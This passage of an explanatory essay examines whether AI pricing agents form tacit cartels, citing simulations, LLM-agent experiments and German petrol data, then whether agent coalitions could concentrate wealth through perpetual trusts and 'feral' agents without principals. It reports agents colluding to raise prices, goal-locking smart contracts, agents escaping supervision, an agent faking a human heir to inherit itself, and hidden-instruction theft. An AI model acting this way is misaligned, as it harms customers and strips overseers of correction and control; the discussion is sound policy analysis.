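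*'Artificial stupidity' made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes a working paper in which Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and a colleague found something similar among simulated trading bots. Traders with information about an asset normally compete by trading heavily on that information, which moves the price and uses up the profit. Dou and his colleagues put bots trained by reinforcement learning into markets with different amounts of noise, meaning price movements that carry no useful information. In many cases, the bots all held back from trading heavily and earned more than they would have by competing.

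The bots came to collude in two ways. Some traded cautiously until a large price swing, then traded very aggressively. This resembles the punishment in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, because a large swing can be a sign that another bot has stopped trading cautiously. Others permanently abandoned a risky strategy after a bad result, even where aggressive trading would have earned more. Dou and his colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". Each bot misjudged its own best choice, but they all profited because they all made the same mistake.

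Economists disagree about whether to call this collusion. Calvano and colleagues use the word only when rewards and punishments keep prices up. They point to an earlier simulation by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which sellers with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more than far-sighted sellers did. Such sellers could not enforce anything, so they had probably just failed to learn. Calvano and colleagues also expect firms to drop software that makes gross mistakes.

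That expectation is less comforting when everybody makes the same mistake. A firm usually judges its software by profit, and on the lemonade street A's mistaken belief brings in $80 a day instead of nothing, so the student has no reason to look for an error. But nothing protects this kind of high price from undercutting. A fourth stall that tested $2 on a sunny afternoon would take all the customers, and A, B and C might be slow to respond. Mistakes are therefore a plausible source of high prices among agents with similar training, but they support the pessimists' case less strongly than punishment does.

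To count as collusion, a high price also has to be one that customers will pay. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes two simple pricing bots on Amazon that reacted to each other's prices in 2011 until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. It would be odd to call that a cartel, since nobody earns anything at that price.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that prices can stay above the competitive level even when sellers do not threaten one another and none of them fails to optimise. Economists have generally assumed that one or the other was necessary. In the paper's model, one seller uses an algorithm that meets an ordinary standard of good learning called no-regret, which means that over time it earns about as much as the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices. The second seller then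 picks a pricing strategy that does not depend on what the first one does.

An example with only A and B shows how this can raise prices. Suppose B charges $1.50 on half of the days and $3 on the other half, at random. A can charge just under $1.50, win every customer and earn almost $105 a day. Or it can charge just under $3, sell nothing on B's cheap days and earn almost $240 on the others, for an average of almost $120 a day. If a learning algorithm sets A's price, it will settle on the higher one. B then sells 210 cups on each of its cheap days and averages $52.50 a day.

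Both stalls make money, and customers can no longer buy lemonade for $1. Yet B's prices do not depend on A's, so they cannot serve as a threat. B could win more customers tomorrow by also undercutting A on the expensive days, but A's algorithm would gradually learn to cut its own price, and B would lose the arrangement that was earning it $52.50.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* shows that the second seller can secure a constant fraction of monopoly revenue in this way. With a stricter kind of no-regret algorithm, the two strategies even form a Nash equilibrium, so neither seller could gain by switching to a different one. The proof puts prices within a constant factor of the monopoly price, which is weaker than the claim sometimes drawn from it, that prices end near the monopoly level. If the monopoly price is $3, a price of $1.50 would also count. Even so, searching software for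 punishments would not detect this kind of collusion, because the strategies don't use any.

*Pricing with algorithms* (2022) studies a related model in which two sellers each choose an algorithm instead of a price. Sellers change prices far more often than they replace their software, so choosing an algorithm commits them for a while to responding in a particular way, without any collateral or contract. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition.

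### German petrol stations

All the evidence above comes from proofs and simulations. The main evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effects in a paper also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, which Clark and Ershov's article summarises.

Stations do not announce what software they use, so Assad and colleagues had to infer it. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, how it reacted to crude oil prices, and how it reacted to local weather. If at least two of these four changed sharply within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes happened in the summer of 2017, when the software arrived.

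Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software when its business is already changing. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy for its headquarters' decision to support it. They reasoned that a push from headquarters makes a station more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to its local market.

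Clark and Ershov report that adoption, measured this way, raised margins by roughly 15%. In the published study, margins were higher only for stations that had competitors. This suggests that better demand prediction by the software was not the whole explanation, since it should have helped stations without local rivals too. In markets with two or three stations, Clark and Ershov find that margins rose only if every station had adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none had.

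The stations' behaviour also fits the theory. After all the stations in a market had adopted, each became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station has little to gain from cutting its price if it knows its rivals will match the cut at once.

The study's numbers should be cited with care because sources report them differently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives increases of 9% for stations with competitors and 28% in two-station markets, both from the 2020 working paper. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) attributes the 28% to the 2024 publication. A summary of a 2024 talk by Ershov on the website of MSI, a marketing research institute (2024), gives 30% for markets with two or three stations. Some of the difference may come from how markets were grouped. The published abstract gives no percentages,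 but the pattern is the same in every version and matters more to the argument than the exact size of the increases.

Even so, the study cannot show what the software was doing. Assad and colleagues did not observe which program each station used. If neighbouring stations bought the same one, its supplier may have coordinated their prices, or identical programs may have made similar choices without responding to one another. Clark and Ershov also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms. Petrol is an unusually favourable market for tacit collusion, with a nearly identical product, a few local sellers and public prices that change many times a day. The German results suggest that algorithmic collusion can happen outside the laboratory, but they do not show how common it is elsewhere.

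### Why human managers may be less dangerous

Human managers also want profit, and they formed cartels long before pricing software existed, but they are rather bad at colluding without talking. Jan Potters and Sigrid Suetens's review of laboratory experiments, which Calvano and colleagues quote, found that two sellers often colluded tacitly, three rarely did, and four or more almost never did. Newer experiments show that groups of three or four people sometimes manage it, but people generally need meetings and messages to fix prices, and those leave evidence.

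A manager who colludes also risks personal penalties. The CMA lists fines of up to 10% of annual turnover for firms, and fines, disqualification as a director or criminal conviction for individuals. It offers leniency to firms that report a cartel and up to £250,000 to informants. Suppose a student selling lemonade in person would gain $80 a day from an illegal agreement but faced a 1% daily chance of a penalty as bad as losing $10,000. The expected loss would be $100 a day, so the student would refuse. An agent that maximises the stall's profit might take a fine into account, but it has no career to protect and cannot go to prison. If it reaches the same price tacitly, there may be no illegal agreement to report.

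People also interfere with software that would otherwise keep prices high. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants could choose whether to use a pricing algorithm. When they could delegate pricing to it, prices started higher than in the other versions of the game, but fell in later rounds because participants repeatedly overrode the algorithms and undercut other algorithms' prices. The experiment provided only limited evidence that algorithms encourage collusion when people decide whether to adopt them.

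Optimists can fairly take this as a sign that simulations exaggerate the danger. But it was impatient participants who spoiled the high prices, and an autonomous economic agent removes them from the process because nobody has to approve each price. Clark and Ershov report that, according to the software's developers, a large majority of their customers already let it run without human intervention.

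Agents can also collude without anyone wanting a cartel. A manager who proposes a cartel knows what it is, and a colleague may object. But "maximise profit" sounds like an ordinary business instruction, and thousands of principals can give it separately without thinking about competitors. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer, Tosato and colleagues report substantial tacit collusion from such a prompt. If A, B and C each follow this instruction and the price rises to $3, each student sees only that the stall is doing well.

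This part of the case depends heavily on agents being told only to seek profit. A principal could also tell an agent to obey competition law, ignore rivals' prices or stop at a given margin, and investigators can test a program in a simulated market, which they could never do with a manager. Pessimists expect few principals to accept lower profits voluntarily, particularly if their competitors don't. They worry even more about abandoned stalls, where nobody is left to tell the agent to stop.

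## The case that agent cartels are fragile

People who think agent cartels are fragile doubt that stalls A, B and C could keep charging $3 on a real street, even though all three would like to. A seller can hide a discount, a newcomer can set up next door and customers can walk away. Human cartels have always faced these problems. AI agents make some of them worse, but they also make cheats easier to catch.

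### How cartels break down

A could keep $3 on its sign and quietly give a nearby office 50 cents off every cup. B and C would notice only that they were selling less, which could also be due to the weather. If they start a price war whenever sales drop, they will sometimes punish partners who did nothing wrong, but if they never do, everyone can cheat without being punished. Agents help the cartel when prices are public, because they can check every rival every minute. They may hurt it when prices are private, because they can negotiate a separate discount with each customer for almost nothing.

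Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how seeing each other's past prices affects the prices sellers set. Their sellers ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available language model. Prices settled 22% above the competitive level when two sellers could see each other's past prices, and 7% above it when only one could.

Better forecasts can also tempt a seller to cheat, as *Collusion by Algorithm* (2019) shows in a theoretical model. Suppose δ is 0.8 and the stalls know that tomorrow's heat will triple demand. On an ordinary day, A would gain about $160 by undercutting, less than the $320 its future share of the cartel is worth. On the hot day, it would gain about $480. To remove the temptation, the stalls would have to lower their price to about $1.85 that day.

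Unequal costs also make it harder for a cartel to agree on how to divide sales. If C finds cheaper lemons and its cost falls to 50 cents a cup, an equal share of the cartel's sales, 40 cups, earns it $100 a day. But C could earn about $120 by selling 240 cups at just under $1, a price A and B cannot match without losing money. C will therefore want at least 48 of the cartel's 120 cups, which leaves A and B with at most 36 each. Agents can calculate such a split instantly, but C has a reason to exaggerate how cheap its lemons are, so A and B have a reason to doubt its claim. Agreeing on a split would be even harder without exchanging messages.

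However, some differences help a cartel. When Keppo and colleagues paired a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) with one that had 14 billion, prices were still 21% above the competitive level, although the pair took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model held its price fairly steady, and the smaller one learned to follow.

Customers can also break a cartel if they notice which seller is cheaper. If A cuts its price to $2.90 and only a quarter of the other stalls' customers find out, A's profit rises from $80 to about $120. If every customer has a shopping agent that compares all the stalls before each purchase, A's profit rises to $239 instead. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, in which shopping platforms could destabilise collusion by steering customers to cheaper sellers. Customers' own agents could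 steer them the same way without a platform's intervention.

The benefit to A is still small if B and C match its price within a minute. Shopping agents can get around this by buying in bulk. If they pool a month of orders, ask for sealed bids and give the whole order to the lowest bidder, a stall that bids just under $3 wins about $7,200, and its rivals cannot respond for 30 days. A daily δ of 0.98 is high enough for three stalls that set prices every day, but over 30 days it shrinks to 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55, below the 2/3 that three sellers need. This works only if the shopping agents are loyal to the customers. An agent that takes a commission from the stalls might not look for a better price.

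### A fourth stall arrives

High prices also attract new sellers. Suppose A, B and C are charging $3 a cup when D, whose cost is also $1 a cup, sets up on the street. The incumbents can ignore D, share the street with it or fight.

| What the incumbents do | Price customers pay | Each incumbent's daily profit | D's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at $3 while D undercuts them | $2.90 | $0 | $239 |
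| Share the customers equally with D | $3 | $60 | $60 |
| Cut the price to cost | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| Go below cost while D stops selling | $0.80 | −$16.80 | $0 |

To keep the price at $3, the incumbents have to give D a quarter of the sales, which costs each of them $20 a day. They could pay D to stay away, but D would want at least the $60 it could earn by selling, so this would cost them at least as much. The δ each stall needs also rises, from 2/3 to 3/4.

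A price war could be cheaper if D soon gave up. Suppose it leaves after k days and the incumbents then go back to earning $80 each. The war is better for them than sharing if

δ^k × 80 ≥ 60, and therefore δ^k ≥ 3/4

The incumbents can afford to fight for 28 days if δ is 0.99, but for only one day if it is 0.8. D has little reason to leave, because it still covers its costs at $1. If the incumbents cut the price to 80 cents, they sell 252 cups and lose about $50 a day between them, while D can stop selling and wait. A human stallholder would have to earn a living in the meantime, but idle software costs very little to keep, so D can come back as soon as the price goes up.

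If the cartel shares the street, E and F may want the same deal. If newcomers keep arriving as long as they can earn $10 a day, the street will eventually have 24 stalls, and A's daily profit will have fallen from $80 to $10. At a δ of 0.8, the sixth stall would already break the cartel. But if the stalls check prices every minute, δ is close enough to 1 for all 24 to keep charging customers $3. The cartel's profit would then be spread over far more stalls than the street needs.

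New entrants therefore reduce each member's profit, but they lower the price only if one of them would rather undercut than join. D might undercut because it plans to stay for only a week, because its principal told it to win customers quickly, or because its software does not recognise the others' steady $3 price as an invitation to match it. Keppo and colleagues found some support for this. When they paired a patient seller with one told to maximise only its immediate profit, prices were 10% above the competitive level instead of 22%. A language model paired with a Q-learning program never reached a stable high price in 1,000 rounds.

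The CMA notes that pricing software can lower the cost of entering a market, which should help newcomers like D. The software helps much less where the main obstacle is legal or physical. For example, if the city licenses only three stalls, D cannot open a fourth however cheap its agent is. Similarly, a new petrol station still needs land.

### Problems with the early simulations

Those who think agent cartels are fragile also question the main evidence that software learns to punish price cuts, the Q-learning experiment by Calvano and colleagues. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, point out that with a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, less than 0.1% of a seller's total discounted profit comes after period 165. The sellers needed at least 400,000 periods to settle. Hettich's *Algorithmic Collusion* estimates that the average training run would take more than three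 years even at 30 price changes an hour, the most that Amazon's system allowed in 2020. The sellers set almost all of their first 165 prices at random, and earned more than the competitive profit only because most of the allowed prices were above the competitive level. If the allowed prices had been centred on the competitive price, random pricing would have earned the sellers 22% less than competing.

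Den Boer and colleagues also studied a simpler version in which each seller could charge only the competitive price or the monopoly price, so they could check every possible strategy. About 57% of runs ended without an equilibrium backed by punishment, yet both sellers were charging the monopoly price about 75% of the time. Punishment therefore could not explain all the high prices.

They also show that a price war followed by a recovery does not prove that punishment is holding the price up. Suppose B lowers its price for one day after A undercuts it, and A keeps its own price low for one extra day after a cut. If someone forces A to cut its price, both stalls charge the low price the next day and return to the high price the day after, and A has lost money. This looks like successful punishment. But if A never responds when B undercuts it, B could take A's customers every day without being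 punished, so the high price lasts only until B tries this.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, looked for such missed opportunities in the full version with 15 prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers, then switched learning off. As in the original experiment, a one-period price cut led to a price war and was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But forcing a seller to raise its price set off the same kind of war, even though a cartel would have little reason to punish a price increase. They then calculated the best possible response to each trained seller and found that it would have earned 17.5% more on average than the strategies the sellers had discovered.

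The strategy a seller learns with one rival is also of little use with others. Calvano and colleagues found that profits collapsed when they re-paired trained sellers, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso later found that prices fell 80% of the way back towards the competitive level. Relearning takes tens of thousands of periods, and sellers may not have that long in a market where rivals come and go or update their software.

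Learning agents may appear to collude because they explore too little, meaning they don't try enough other prices to find better strategies. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied agents that buy and sell a storable good, as battery operators do with electricity. The agents quickly reached what looked like collusion. Abada and Lambin argue that poor exploration could have produced this result without any sophisticated strategy. They also find that a regulator could improve the outcome by intervening while the agents learn. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* describes later work in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough did not collude.

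Firms might not choose Q-learning at all. Den Boer and colleagues compared it with Exp3, a standard learning rule that keeps no record of rivals' prices. With a δ of 0.9999, two Q-learning sellers each scored 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 the monopoly profit. If one seller switched to Exp3, it scored 0.62 and its rival 0.26. If both switched, they scored 0.37 each. Choosing the software is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma, since each firm does better with Exp3 whatever the other uses. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the simulated firms start at the same moment with the same settings, which in practice might require an explicit cartel agreement.

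### Replies to the critics

In a later paper, Calvano and colleagues classify their 2020 result as genuine collusion rather than spurious collusion, where sellers fail to notice that undercutting would be profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reply that the collusion is genuine only when tested against a one-period price cut, and spurious when tested against the best available plan.

Other researchers have tried to strengthen the case for concern. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that under certain conditions Q-learning sellers can lock in high prices, and gives a minimum probability that they will, for any number of sellers. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) describes an agent that learns to model its rivals, and argues that the usual objections can be met with slightly more complex algorithms. Den Boer and colleagues themselves think someone could build a pricing program that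 colludes well. It would have to work out whether a rival's high price is an invitation to collude or just naive pricing, and compete if the rival isn't offering to cooperate.

The critics have a stronger case about why prices were high in these simulations than about whether customers should worry. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that prices were well above the competitive level, and a customer who pays $3 for lemonade is no better off if the sellers reached that price by mistake. The critics also have not shown that human sellers would collude more than software. In the experiments in Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), markets could become more collusive when algorithms replaced people, including three-firm markets where most firms used an algorithm and the human sellers were inexperienced.

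The objection about slow learning hardly applies to language models. In Keppo and colleagues' study, pairs of agents settled after 195 rounds on average, which would take about eight days at one price change an hour. For these agents, the case for fragility has to depend on the number of sellers and the differences between them.

Keppo and colleagues' results on the number of sellers are encouraging but uneven. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five, and the groups of five never settled. The 3% figure uses the lowest of the five prices, so it may understate what most customers would pay. The sellers in each market also started at the same time, so the experiment does not show what happens when a newcomer joins an established group.

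Differences between sellers gave much weaker protection with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Two patient sellers running on it priced 57% above the competitive level. Unequal patience reduced this to 36% and unequal data to 42%, both higher than the 22% that two identical DeepSeek sellers had reached. Each setup was run only five times, but the results suggest that variety among sellers can't be relied on alone to prevent high prices.

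### What the fragile view predicts

If cartels of agents are fragile, prices should fall towards the competitive level as the number of sellers rises from two to five or more. They should fall further when the sellers use different models, see different data or give different weight to the future. Prices should also fall, and stay lower, when a new seller joins an established group, especially if it runs on different software. Private discounts should appear where agents can offer them, and customers with shopping agents should pay less than those without.

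Agents that openly agree on a price can often be expected to break the agreement when they would gain by doing so, as some have in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses. Some people who think agent cartels are fragile add that existing law can deal with those that hold together. The strongest evidence against their view would be a high price that survives after a fourth or fifth seller enters the market with its own model, its own instructions and every opportunity to undercut the others.

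## The case that coalitions will concentrate wealth under fixed goals

A fourth stall may bring the price of lemonade back down to $1, but it doesn't affect who owns the street. Suppose A, B and C compete honestly on price and put the $45 a day they save on delivery into a joint fund. At 5% a year after inflation, the $1.6 million they pay in over a century would grow to about $43 million. By then the fund could own the lemon depot, the pitches and the café next door. No customer would have overpaid, and a regulator would have no cartel to break up. The three students would be long dead, but the fund would still be following an instruction to earn as much as possible, and nobody alive would have the authority to change it.

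The most pessimistic observers therefore worry more about concentrated ownership than about high prices. Customers stop losing money once a new competitor or a court ends a cartel, but the cartel's members can keep the property they own. If they own most of a street, they still decide who may trade there.

### Why agents might save more than families do

Heirs can spend a family fortune, divide it or invest it badly. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that without strong redistribution, inequality keeps rising because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir reverses it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) think Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about a future in which machines do the work. When he shared the essay, Patel predicted that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors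 would end up controlling whole galaxies.

Trammell and Patel are writing about human heirs. An agent has no heir to squander its wealth, never retires, and consumes only what it needs to keep running.

A coalition also protects its members against accidents. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, point out that an agent on a blockchain can go bankrupt but cannot die. It freezes when its wallet cannot pay for the next transaction and restarts when anyone adds money, even decades later. If A runs out of money, its coalition partners B and C may have a reason to revive it.

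A coalition can also make its members' goals harder to change. Suppose the three stalls hold their fund in a smart contract, and any stall that changes its instructions forfeits its third of the fund. If A's student died and the student's daughter wanted to give the money to a school instead, she would lose A's share by changing A's goal, and B and C would carry on as before.

### What compounding does over a century

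Suppose a pool of agent-run money starts with 1% of all wealth and grows 5% a year, while everyone else's wealth grows 2%. After t years the pool's share is:

0.01 × 1.05^t / (0.01 × 1.05^t + 0.99 × 1.02^t)

After 100 years the pool's wealth is 1.315 out of a total of 8.487, or about 15.5%. The pool would own half of all wealth after about 159 years.

The agents don't have to be brilliant investors for this to happen. If everyone earns 5% but people spend three points of it and the agents spend nothing, the growth rates are exactly 5% and 2%. The calculation does assume that the pool reinvests everything, that its returns never fall, and that nobody taxes, steals or wastes any of it. Small changes to these assumptions make a large difference:

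| What happens to the pool's 5% return | Share after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pool reinvests all of it | 4.1% | 15.5% | 77% |
| Taxes or fees take 1 point | 2.6% | 6.6% | 33% |
| Taxes or fees take 2 points | 1.6% | 2.6% | 6.6% |
| The pool pays 4 points to living people | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A tax that everyone pays at the same rate would barely matter, because the result depends on the gap between the two growth rates. To slow the pool's growth, a tax has to fall more heavily on wealth that nobody spends.

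Theft is a bigger threat to agents than to most investors, because attackers can hide instructions in the text an agent reads. If a single pool has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, it has only a 37% chance of lasting a century. A coalition could divide the money among many agents, so that it would lose about 1% a year rather than risk the whole sum. It would still end up with about 6% of all wealth. But if its members all run on the same model, one attack might work on every wallet.

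Economists disagree most about whether returns would fall. A second hammer is of little use to a carpenter with one pair of hands, and capital has become less profitable as it has grown faster than the workforce. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, explains this through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap workers for machines when relative prices change. Most estimates put it well below one, where extra capital lowers returns so fast that capital's share of income does not keep growing. Trammell and Patel's case depends on AI raising the elasticity, since a machine that can also swing the hammer doesn't need the carpenter. If the pool's return instead fell steadily from 5% to 2% over the century, its share would reach only about 4% and then stop growing.

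Sceptics also point to endowments, the funds that universities and charities invest for the long term. They argue that most endowments underperform or come to serve the people who manage them. An agent needs only an average return, so it could avoid some of this by buying a cheap index fund and doing nothing else. It would find it harder to stop others from taking its returns. An agent draws no salary, but it depends on other companies for its model and servers, and a supplier that knew the agent could not leave might raise its price until it took most of the return.

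Starting with 1% of all wealth is also a generous assumption. A pool that began with 0.01% would need about 160 years to reach 1%. Ling and colleagues found at most $20.3 million of independent trade among today's agents, so a large pool would almost certainly have to begin with money that rich people deliberately left to it.

### How the law restrained the dead hand

Lawyers have long worried about dead-hand control, in which people go on directing their property after they die. The traditional English and American remedy is the rule against perpetuities. *Perpetuities or Taxes?* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2006) quotes the classic wording by the jurist John Chipman Gray, under which an interest in property is valid only if it must vest, if at all, no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the interest was created. An interest vests when it is settled who will get the property.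 If the student leaves the stall to "the first of my descendants to become a doctor", the gift fails because that descendant might not qualify for 300 years. A gift to the student's living daughter, and then to her children when they turn 21, is valid.

According to Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, the rule is meant to keep property marketable and to stop owners from making arrangements for a future they cannot foresee. It applies only to interests that are still uncertain, and charitable trusts are exempt, so a fund "for the poor of the street" could always run for ever.

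By the end of 2005, 21 American states had abolished the rule against perpetuities for trusts. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's evidence favours tax as the explanation, rather than rich people's wish to control their descendants. In 1986 Congress introduced a tax on transfers that skip a generation, with an exemption that made long trusts attractive. Three states had dropped the rule before then, and they find no sign that this brought those states extra trust business. After 1986, abolishing the rule added about $6 billion to a state's trust assets. They estimate that roughly $100 billion had moved by 2003, but warn that this figure is imprecise. The law professor Ray Madoff also blames competition between states and lobbying by banks, as the ABA Journal reports in *States' Repeal of Rule Against Perpetuities Creates US Aristocracy, Law Prof Says*.

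This history weakens the pessimists' case a little, because it suggests that few people want to keep controlling their wealth after death when it saves no tax. But it has also made a legal vehicle for doing so widely available. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff suspect that some demand would survive the end of the tax advantage, since lawyers now have the forms ready.

States are still loosening the old limits. Minnesota used to uphold any interest that actually vested within 90 years, and Faegre Drinker's *Updates to Minnesota Trust Law* explains that a 2025 law extended this to 500 years. Gislason & Hunter's *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota* counts more than 30 other states that allow trusts to last beyond 90 years, and some, such as South Dakota, have no limit at all. *Trust the Process* (2025) calculates that one South Dakota trust company serves almost 5% of the world's billionaires, based on the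 company's client figures. At the growth rates above, the pool would own 12% of all wealth after 90 years and practically everything after 500. A 500-year limit would not prevent this, although the assumptions would surely fail long before then.

Waggoner (2010), in *Curtailing Dead-Hand Control*, reports that the American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, declared the movement towards perpetual trusts ill advised. Horowitz and Sitkoff, in *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts*, find that nine state constitutions prohibit perpetuities, including those of five states that have passed statutes to permit perpetual trusts. On the other side, Shepard, in *Which the Deader Hand*, accepts that some dead-hand problems remain but thinks the old rule against perpetuities is far too blunt to address them.

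### Trusts with an AI on either side

A trust traditionally needs a beneficiary, a person who can go to court if the trustee misuses the money. A purpose trust has a goal instead, such as looking after a dog. In *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, Crawford (2026) notes that American law now permits trusts for animals and cryopreserved remains, and most likely for the perpetual maintenance of an AI companion. She argues that beneficiaries mainly served to enforce the trust. Because a dog or a chatbot cannot sue, purpose trusts leave more power with trustees. Crawford wants stricter duties for trustees, more oversight, time limits and caps on how much money such a trust can hold.

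An AI system could also help run the trust. Murphy (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, describes a model trained on the emails, journals and hypothetical decisions of the settlor, the person who creates the trust. Murphy, an estate lawyer, thinks current law does not allow software to be a trustee, because nobody can sue it or hold it liable. He suggests getting around this by appointing a limited liability company as trustee, with a human manager whose contract requires them to follow the AI's directions. He presents the manager as a safeguard against errors, but the safeguard is weak if the contract leaves the manager no discretion.

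In *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, Catanzaro (2024) makes the legal version of the pessimists' argument. He argues that legislatures weakened the old limits without anticipating technology that could carry a person's intentions forward after death. A written will doesn't cover most of what happens later, so living people have to fill the gaps, whereas a trained model can answer new questions indefinitely. Catanzaro fears that this will make property impossible to sell, consolidate extreme wealth and produce what he calls a "techno-feudal Necrocracy". He wants states to reconsider their retreat from the rule against perpetuities.

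Other lawyers would reply that courts can change a trust when circumstances change. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law from 2000, makes this easier, and by 2006 Schanzenbach and Sitkoff counted 14 states that had adopted it. Such changes are often needed. Pennell and Weisbord, whose work Jotwell reviews, describe a "dead hand paradox" in which settlors who try to control a trust more tightly are less likely to get what they wanted. For example, a settlor might forbid the sale of shares in a company that later collapses.

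AI could weaken this remedy, because judges often justify a change by asking what the settlor would have wanted. Murphy gives the example of Beryl Buck, who left money for the needy of one California county. When the fortune grew enormously, her trustees considered helping other counties too, and the courts had to interpret her intentions. If the courts could have consulted a model of Buck, they would have had an answer and less room to reach a different one. But such a model could also make a trust more flexible, for example by selling the shares in the failing company, which would remove one of the usual reasons for going to court.

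### Feral agents

Hu and Fangting call agents with no living principal "feral", by analogy with domestic animals that have gone wild. An agent can lose its principal because the person dies or loses the keys to the agent's wallet, or because the online organisation that owned it falls apart through lack of interest. Nothing on the blockchain records the change. A court can give orders to a trustee, but if an agent is feral, a court with a valid order may have nobody to deliver it to.

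Hu and Fangting stress that a feral agent can do harm without malfunctioning. Free-ranging cats kill between 1.3 and 4 billion birds a year in the United States because they are good at hunting. A feral trading agent would likewise keep the skills its principal gave it but lose the supervision. Their closest real example is Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 in which agents hold their own wallets, issue tokens to pay for their computing and create successors. Its agents began to behave differently from one another, partly through exposure to social media.

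That example counts against the idea of permanently fixed goals. Hu and Fangting expect a feral agent's behaviour to drift as its software changes and markets reward some strategies over others, until it does whatever keeps it solvent. Agents might also give up their instructions in deals with one another. Drift may be no improvement for the people on the street, because they cannot correct the fund whether it pursues the goal a dead student typed or one that nobody chose.

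Hu and Fangting explored a remedy by writing a fictional Ethereum standard, ERC-42424, dated 2035. It requires every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. When a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir does not, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a publicly governed commons.

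They then attacked their own design with help from language models. Someone could take over the agents by bribing witnesses to declare a living owner dead. Worse, a contract that hands over valuable property when a particular person dies gives the heir a reason to have that person killed. More checks on deaths and identities reduce these risks, but they reintroduce the notaries and courts that blockchains were meant to avoid. In the final attack, the agent hires people to pass the identity checks for an invented human, names that human as its heir and in effect inherits itself. An agent could also ignore the standard. The exercise identifies ways such a system could fail, but because it is design fiction, it doesn't show how likely those failures are.

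*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a similar piece of design fiction, takes the opposite approach and keeps the dead in charge. A person sits for a long interview about what the agent may do, with what money and for how long. The resulting will binds the agent like a constitution, even when the agent upgrades to a newer model. The living can shut the agent down only by a procedure the person agreed to before dying.

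Feral agents are much less worrying as owners of a large share of the economy than as owners of a wallet. Hu and Fangting note that stablecoin companies can freeze an agent's money and that websites can refuse to deal with it. Most wealth also consists of assets such as land and company shares, which depend on registers and courts. The state could therefore act against a fund that owned 15% of everything in ways it could not act against a small trading bot. The pessimists' most plausible long-lived fund has a legal trustee and good lawyers, but legislatures can still restrict it by changing the law.

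### Should AI systems own property?

Forbidding AI systems from owning anything would prevent such funds, but some researchers think it would make the future more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under current law, humans and capable AI systems would face a prisoner's dilemma in which each does best by disabling the other first. They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as companies can, so that both sides benefit from a long series of small trades.

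Suppose an AI system could earn $100 a year by trading with people, or seize $1,000 once and never trade again. If it can keep its earnings and has a yearly discount factor δ of 0.95, trade is worth 100/(1 − 0.95), or $2,000, which is more than it would gain by seizure. If the law lets it keep nothing, trade is worth nothing to it and seizure looks attractive. A more patient system has even more reason to keep trading peacefully. But patience also makes it reinvest, so the systems that would be safest to trade with are also the most likely to end up owning most of the wealth.

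*The case for AI property rights* adds that owners protect each other's property out of self-interest. The other American states could take Alaska's wealth, roughly $1 trillion, but nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards. AI systems with their own assets would have a similar reason to leave human property alone. According to the essay, this fails if one system becomes overwhelmingly powerful, or if AI systems coordinate so well that they can rob humans while still trusting each other. Perfect coordination is unlikely, in the essay's view, because even rational parties hide information and struggle to make binding promises. The argument is still weakest for a tightly committed coalition.

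A commenter on an online post about *AI Rights for Human Safety* raised the concern that sufficiently capable systems would soon own everything. Secure property rights do not prevent this. They would protect people's savings from theft, but those people's share of total wealth could still shrink every year.

The alternative is to let AI systems administer assets only on behalf of people, with a duty to act in ways the owner would approve of. Supporters of this approach worry that even well-meaning systems with their own money might give it to a fund run by the most capable among them, which would then spend it on the public's behalf like an unelected government. But companies can already own property, so anyone can get around the restriction by founding one, hiring an AI system to run it and telling the system to do whatever it thinks best. Proposed algorithmic corporations would offer a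 more direct way around it.

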